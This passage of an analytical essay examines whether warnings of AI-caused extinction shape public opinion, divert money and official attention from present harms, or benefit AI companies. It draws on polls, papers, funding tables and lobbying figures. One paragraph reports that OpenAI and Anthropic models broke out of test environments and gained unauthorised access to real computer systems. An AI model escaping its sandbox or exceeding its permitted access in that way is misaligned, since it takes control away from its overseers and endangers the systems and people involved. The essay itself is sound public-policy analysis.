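Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The first, that death puts people off, fits their own results badly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and focus group participants who cared about children repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. The second barrier may matter less than it seems, since people do not need to understand exponential growth to feel that AI is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans already thought so. The third explanation is the most convincing, because it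 accounts for why warnings about jobs and children worked and warnings about extinction did not. It may also explain why nuclear war was easier to campaign about. When the television film *The Day After* showed an attack on the United States in 1983, many viewers remembered the Second World War, and pictures of Hiroshima were familiar.

The test used only three messages per theme, so one badly written sentence can sharply lower a whole theme's average. A line about AI as "a good therapist" that made the speaker doubt reality did this to mental health. The method also compares messages only with one another, so the theme that comes last may still persuade many people. Nobody in the study had to sign or send anything, and the focus groups give some reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to political action. People cared about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own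 responsibility.

The team had argued for everyday themes before running the test, so its members had a stake in the result, and they also chose the wording. But the ranking is plausible, and internet search data are consistent with it. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, then stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news of Raine's death spread and searches for "AI suicide" jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues note that search data are volatile and cannot show lasting commitment.

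### What happened to public fear after 2023

Americans' concern that AI could end humanity fell after hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement in 2023, which suggests that warnings alone don't make people afraid. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, a few days after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, after the extinction statement and the British summit, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% of 1,110 adults in a YouGov survey from 27 November to 3 December 2024.

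The warnings may have kept fear from falling further, and the first survey may have caught people at an unusually anxious moment. YouGov worried that its original poll had influenced the answers, because the poll had first asked about the proposed pause and mentioned fears of profound risks. It ran a second poll that dropped this material and let people answer that AI could not end humanity. Levels of concern were almost identical, and 10% chose "impossible". In the same survey, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction by the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about it.

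Concern about AI ending the human race began to rise again in 2025, when YouGov (2025) found more people worried in its summer report than in March. The increase since 2023 has been mostly among liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

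Both groups had access to the same warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain why only one group changed its mind. Trust is a more likely explanation. People may take their view of a distant danger from politicians they already follow, and Donald Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and played down fears about it. Liberals may also have come to distrust an industry they associate with the president. As recently as late 2024, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be confident that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

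### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that this was "not a marketing stunt". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested and no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

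Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who criticised the posts, found these replies more shocking than Coxon's message because former laboratory employees had made similar claims before.

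AI researchers were familiar with numbers like Hubinger's, but most people had never heard them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compared it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a medicine, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

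Coxon suggested little that the general public could do. Fortune (2026) observed that he mainly appealed to other AI researchers, asking them to consider whether they should speak up for different conditions. The suggestion to call legislators came from other people on social media.

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and the share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Trump. About half believed that AI leaders who gave such warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

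Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Comparing this with YouGov's 46% from 2023 doesn't show a huge rise in fear, because more people will be concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Wording can also lower the figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which only 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The gap between 27% in June and 73% in September is therefore very weak evidence about Coxon's influence.

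Questions about the speed of AI development carry the same danger. A Fox News poll from January 2026, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov's figure in May was 71%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in October, a month after Coxon's resignation, from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. The pollsters probably asked different questions of different samples, so the fall from 71% to 64% is weak evidence that the most widely read extinction warning of the year calmed people down.

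Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked one question that allows a fair comparison, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points since the previous April. The large increase came before Coxon's post. In September, after the post, the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Because the question is about daily life, it cannot show whether more people came to fear extinction. But if talk of extinction had distracted people from ordinary harms, the figure should have dropped in September, and it fell by only two points.

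Fear of extinction may still have grown. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, points to a general increase in worry. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Those incidents were both evidence of the danger and a reason to listen to Coxon, and a national poll cannot separate their effect from that of his warning.

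### Afraid, but voting on something else

The best evidence that voters can fear AI without considering it a top issue comes from the summer poll that Jain presented. In that poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI.

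Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too harsh. They had only two choices, and someone who cannot pay for food or medicine may reasonably put those first without being indifferent to extinction. Some respondents may also have agreed that extinction was likely without giving it much thought, as people often do in surveys. Still, a politician reading the poll would see little reward in campaigning on the subject. The poll predates Coxon's post, so the share naming AI may have grown since. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among important problems.

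People may also doubt that their vote would make a difference. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage on AI, although 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling it. A voter who fears extinction but sees no difference between the candidates on AI has no reason to base their vote on it.

The autumn polls show plenty of support for caution. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But extinction is only one of several reasons to want this. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published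 on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted companies to slow development, not stop it.

The desire to control AI did not replace the desire to protect jobs. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own. He could already picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Trippenbach and colleagues think talk of extinction lacks this kind of personal connection.

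### The local votes on data centres

Data centres were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Some communities also voted on data centres that month, and opponents cited electricity bills, water use and pollution.

Americans were complaining about electricity bills before the September warnings. RealClearPolling reported a poll from early 2026 in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern about AI, while 24% chose power cuts and 21% job losses. Axios noted that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

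The campaigns fit the message test well, since opponents focused on a concrete, local problem that would affect people's own bills. They also had a simple way to act, because a town can refuse a building permit but cannot stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training a new model. The difference in behaviour may therefore reflect what people could vote on as much as what they cared about.

Fear of extinction may also have played some part. A resident frightened by Coxon's post could have voted against a data centre but talked about water because it was more likely to persuade the neighbours. To find out, researchers would need to have asked the same voters for their reasons before and after September, or compared similar towns where the warnings got more or less attention. Without that evidence, the practical complaints are the safer explanation, because people were worried about their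 electricity bills months before Coxon resigned.

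## Do the warnings take money and official attention from present harms?

Reading about extinction did not make people care less about fraud or bias in the headline experiments, but officials and funders have to divide limited time, staff and money, and survey respondents do not. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on AI in a year, with four witnesses at each, has 40 seats to fill. If ten go to people who study extinction, 30 remain for everyone else, even if every member cares about biased hiring software as much as before. A regulator must likewise divide its staff, and a foundation its grants. The distraction hypothesis could therefore hold for governments even if it is false of the public.

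It could also be false of both. If the warnings persuaded the committee to hold fifteen hearings, giving ten seats to extinction would leave 50 for other subjects, ten more than before.

### The critics' case

The complaint that such warnings are a distraction predates the public warnings of 2023. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020. Many felt that stories about superintelligence, though important, could distract people from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". The interviewees thought the missing stories were largely about everyday uses of AI, such as care for the elderly, so they worried that its potential benefits were being neglected as well as its harms.

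The interviews show what these experts feared. Chubb and colleagues did not examine any budgets, and they say they did not study the stories in circulation. Some of the experts' confident claims also look weaker now. Almost all of them considered superintelligence a subject for fiction, and one scientist said that no AI system could do "anything like what most humans can do".

The journal *Nature* made the complaint famous in June 2023 with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) attributes two main objections to the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists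 dominate the discussion, leaving out people with other knowledge.

Lennard (2026) restated the case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had just joined the calls for a slowdown. Lennard does not claim to know whether they were sincere, but writes that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" either way. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

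That opposition is awkward for her argument, because it grew during three years of extinction warnings. Lennard could reply that the September 2026 warnings were much louder than earlier ones and that their effect would take time to appear.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder version of the complaint. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he also worried about "1,000 other things". He wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. His point is more useful than a general complaint about distraction because it names a policy that might be neglected. But he gives no example of a legislature that dropped such a policy to discuss extinction.

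### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into a formal argument.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
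2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

**Conclusion:** Talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. To test the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The table gives their answers.

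| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. More money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and campaigners | Probably not. They already had power and resources | Possibly, but companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation |
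| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Leaders legislate for future AI | Recent evidence suggests not | The evidence points the other way | In principle, yes |

Their main evidence on legislation comes from the United States. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

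They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always zero-sum and a large danger can lead people to look at smaller ones. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced material from the training data, which might do nothing to stop a future system from pursuing its own goals. Overall, they conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

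This is a fair verdict on the reconstructed argument, but that argument omits the simplest way the warnings could displace work on present harms, which is for an official with one free afternoon or one vacant post to use it on extinction risk. Newsom's veto is little evidence about whether this happens, because Californian legislators had already spent time on the bill he rejected. A researcher who wanted to know how much attention it took from present harms would have to go through the hearing transcripts, count the minutes on each subject and note who testified.

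Swoboda and colleagues also point out that attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But overall interest in AI has grown enormously since 2022, and attention to bias might have grown faster without the warnings. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such letters distract from present harms, though readers can check the paper's reasoning.

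### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that *Nature*'s editors ignored a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Courts and hospitals already adjust their standards of proof to how harmful a mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one person who is having one would be much worse.

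Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. The day before the launch, they recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

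For AI, Price suggests the much stricter standard of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has about one serious accident per 12 million flights (36.5 million ÷ 3), which Price rounds to one in 10 million. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%, which is 500,000 times that rate. Price calls the comparison crude, but even if the researchers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the risk would still be far above that standard.

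One objection is that the rule would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and that decision-makers should listen to relevant experts. This is a good answer to an editorial telling people to stop talking about the subject. *Nature*'s editors would have needed strong evidence to dismiss the concern, and Price doubts they had it.

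The rule is less helpful to a minister dividing up a budget, because meeting its threshold shows only that a danger deserves attention. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet it too. To decide which should get the next £10 million, the minister needs to know how much that money would reduce each danger.

Suppose £10 million would let a regulator find and correct 2,000 wrongful cuts to people's benefits. Spending it instead on AI safety research that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average (8 billion × 10⁻⁹), which might be a better use of the money. But nobody can currently tell a project that lowers the risk by that much from one that does nothing or one that helps a company build a dangerous system sooner. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund research into which projects work, though a much weaker reason to take inspectors off the benefits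 system, where the regulator can already see what they achieve.

The *Challenger* engineers were in a stronger position because they had designed the parts they were worried about, and their request, to wait for warmer weather, was modest and specific. Price thinks regulators have to deal with both present harms and existential risks, and that a "joined-up approach" would waste less money than two separate camps.

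### Following the money

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown very quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and were expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
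| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| **Total** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** |

The totals are rough because many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. The missing 2025 figure for Astralis also exaggerates the growth. Manifund warns that Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants, including one for $160 million, which equals two-thirds of everything the database shows for the foundation's main AI fund in 2026. Still, the totals tripled, and no plausible correction would change that increase to a decline.

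Not all of this money goes to existential risk. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people. Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws and labelling requirements, which could help victims of fraud today as well as restrain future systems.

Money for present concerns has grown too. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations announced Humanity AI, which commits $500 million over five years to democracy, education, culture, work and security. The MacArthur Foundation reported in 2026 that the coalition's first grants from a shared fund totaled $18 million. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a nineteenth of the expected AI safety total for 2026. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance because it compares one coalition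 with most of the AI safety field and leaves out the universities, trade unions, civil rights groups and ordinary regulators that also pay for work on present harms.

Funding for work on present harms can grow even as its share of the total falls. Suppose this work received $200 million in 2025 and $300 million in 2026. Measured against Manifund's totals, its share would fall from 26% to 14%, although its funding would grow by half. A critic who quoted only the shares could make this look like displacement.

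The answer also depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. If it gave less to AI safety, the money might go to global health or farm animals, and researchers who study biased algorithms might get none of it. In that case the warnings would be taking money from those other causes, not from work on the present harms of AI.

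Funding for work on catastrophic risks could still weaken work on present harms by drawing researchers away. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A computer scientist who could audit either hiring software or dangerous capabilities has a financial reason to choose the second. Work on present harms could then lose staff even while its funding rose, because specialists take years to train. Records of where researchers worked before and after such funding became available could show whether this is happening, which grant totals cannot.

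In Britain, the largest public sums for AI go to developing and using the technology rather than to addressing either kind of risk. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for a plan to expand the country's use and development of AI, of which £240 million, or 12%, is for the AI Security Institute. The UK government separately announced £1.6 billion for AI over four years from its main research funding body. Figures from the science and technology department, DSIT, show the institute's budget falling from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. Displacement is most likely within a fixed budget, because funding a new team on one danger leaves less money for work on another.

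Published research is harder to track than grants. The two large literature reviews of AI safety and existential risk counted papers up to a single date and used different search terms, so they cannot show whether one subject grew at the other's expense. Showing this would require a yearly count using the same terms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, and continued funding for organisations that work on it. The first big warnings came that same year, so the analysis could not have detected a slow decline.

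### Governments that rarely mention extinction

If existential warnings were the main reason governments neglect present harms, those harms should get more attention where officials seldom talk about extinction. African governments are a useful case. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, and assesses the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union.

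All 14 strategies strongly emphasize economic development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies much more. Iluobe and Selvan rate it high in two strategies, medium or medium-high in six and low in six. When governments discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and they say little about the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable AI.

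Present harms therefore dominate the discussion of risk in these documents, but risk often gets much less attention than growth. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up the attitude in 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Six governments paid little attention to AI's harms, and extinction warnings did not contribute to this.

The evidence has limits. Many of these countries are short of money for electricity and schools, so their priorities may be a poor guide to those of the United States or Britain. Official documents also tend to promise more than governments deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for instance, earns a medium-high rating for safety, but its public statements earn a low one. Iluobe and Selvan, who thank attendees at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their ideas, worry that African governments pay too little attention to long-term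 risks. Their findings are just as troubling for anyone who cares mainly about bias or surveillance.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that existential risk and present harms need not be rivals, although the dispute so far has treated them that way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of a single abrupt catastrophe, typically one caused by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

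Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, in which society does not survive a blackout that a healthier one might have survived. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. There is so much fake material in public debate that people no longer know what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot organise a response because nobody trusts them or one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

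On this view, a regulator who limits disinformation or mass surveillance may also reduce existential risk. This makes the distraction hypothesis much weaker, since some work on present harms serves both agendas. Kasirzadeh wants two kinds of oversight. International bodies would closely monitor the most advanced systems, much as they monitor nuclear technology. Separate regulators would watch particular sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole banking system.

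One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that the world can recover from a severe global shock. Kasirzadeh's account shows that a permanent collapse is conceivable but doesn't establish how likely it is. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations.

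The distinction also leaves some of the competition in place. A government that cannot afford both international monitoring and sector regulators will have to choose between them. And some present harms probably contribute nothing to a collapse. A person who wrongly loses a disability benefit has suffered an injustice even if the loss does not weaken civilisation. Officials could still neglect people like this if they valued work on present harms only for its contribution to human survival.

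### What a test of displacement would look like

Britain's AI Security Institute is a rare example of what happens when a public body changes how it describes its task. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to Meyer (2025), it aimed to tackle dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligence, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

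Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was alarmed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the government institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", Fortune (2025) reported. If Hogarth was right, the institute may have been doing little work on bias before the change.

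The institute's new name framed its work around security rather than survival. In a letter explaining the name to a parliamentary committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, and superintelligence is not on the list. While "safety" was in its name, the institute had combined concern about superintelligence with some attention to bias. The case suggests that a new frame can remove a subject from an agency's remit, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction did so.

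A convincing test would compare an agency that adopted existential framing with a similar one that did not. Suppose each spends £30 million a year on present harms. After the first begins to describe AI as a threat to survival, its spending on present harms rises to £31 million, while the other's rises to £35 million. The best estimate of the displacement is then £4 million a year, even though the first agency's spending went up. If spending on present harms had risen to £35 million at both agencies, there would be no sign of displacement, however much the first also spent on extinction risk.

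The researchers would have to check that nothing else, such as the minister or the total budget, had changed at the same time, and whether the missing work had stopped or moved elsewhere. Kyle's letter said that others were dealing with bias. If those others had taken on the same number of staff with the same powers, the institute's accounts would show a loss, but people harmed by biased software would not notice a difference.

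## Do AI companies gain by warning of catastrophe?

Critics who think extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms often add that AI companies profit from the warnings. Few other industries tell the public that their products might kill everyone. Critics offer three explanations for why AI companies do, and tend to mix them together: the warnings advertise the product's power, attract investors, and lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. Evidence about customers can test the first explanation but is of little use for testing the other two.

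### Does fear sell AI?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because customers may assume that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real as well.

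A good test would be to show extinction warnings to some people and not to others, then offer everyone a subscription to an AI product. Hoes and Gilardi did the first part. The headlines they showed made readers rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, so a warning can make the technology seem more powerful. But they didn't offer anyone a subscription, and a reader might come away more impressed by AI and less willing to use it.

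Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt the advertising explanation. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies choose what goes into their commercials and pay to show them, so commercials are a better guide to what they think will sell than a post by an employee who has just resigned. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and talk of extinction seems unlikely to make it more popular.

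In September 2026, three days after Coxon's posts, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and a popular new model is a simpler reason for the demand, though the timing also fits the advertising explanation.

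### Does fear attract investors?

In the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can support themselves. "If you're building humanity's last invention, perhaps normal business metrics become irrelevant," he writes. His argument resembles the theory of deep hype, which holds that a vague and unlimited promise makes a risky stake look worth buying.

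The theory better explains why investors might be attracted to the promise of superintelligence than why they would be attracted to the danger. Investors have good reason to pay for a machine that could do most jobs, but no reason to pay extra because it might kill them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who accepted that estimate and would otherwise pay $100 for a share should offer only $75 to $90. To support the investment explanation, a researcher would have to show that investors pay more for a company that gives warnings than for an equally capable one that doesn't, which would be hard with so few companies to compare.

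Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is the most useful document available on this question. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own staff shared the concern. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Elon Musk's SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

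The company may have written this to meet legal requirements rather than to show off how dangerous its product is. American rules require companies to disclose risks before they sell shares, and investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. The second-longest risk section that Mills counted, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and these are not generally expected to cause human extinction.

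Anthropic seems to have played the danger down where it could choose its emphasis. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He found only brief mentions of existential risk and concluded that Anthropic wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". The investment explanation predicts the opposite. The critics' best evidence is probably the founders' letter to shareholders, which Ortutay quotes. The founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a consequence of the power that investors are buying.

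By then, investors also had ordinary business figures. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and says its cash flow was positive for the first half of the year. O'Sullivan's description of companies that cannot yet support themselves no longer fits Anthropic.

### Do the warnings win rules that hurt rivals?

Regulatory capture means regulation comes to serve the companies it should control. Fixed costs can cause this. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on safety tests. For Anthropic this would be about 0.1% of a single quarter's revenue, but it would take half the income of a start-up that earns $40 million a year. The law could therefore protect Anthropic from competition even if the tests were worthwhile.

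Some members of Congress accuse Anthropic of using safety to freeze out competitors, Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. He quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

To establish capture, we would need to know which provisions a company asked for, whether they hurt its rivals more than the company itself, and whether legislators adopted them for that reason. Most lobbying records give little more than totals. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026:

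| Company | Spending, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 6.5 | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | about 5 | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | 3.53 | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | 2.22 | Nearly doubled |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown very quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. But the companies best known for warning about extinction still spend less than Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. That is slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in six months.

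The aims of this lobbying are less clear than its cost. The Norwegian summary describes the companies as trying to limit regulation and to influence the rules on data centres and advanced models. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog POGO, links a third-quarter jump in spending to the prospect of more regulation. Companies that expect new rules will hire lobbyists whether they want to use those rules against competitors or to stop them.

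Earle reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of the candidates). That is about eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in half a year. Groups affiliated with Anthropic ran a $10 million effort to support Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. He lost to another Democrat after attacks from rival AI interests, including Leading the Future, a group with links to OpenAI. Two companies that both warn about AI ended up on opposite sides of an election, so it is hard to attribute a single regulatory plan to the industry.

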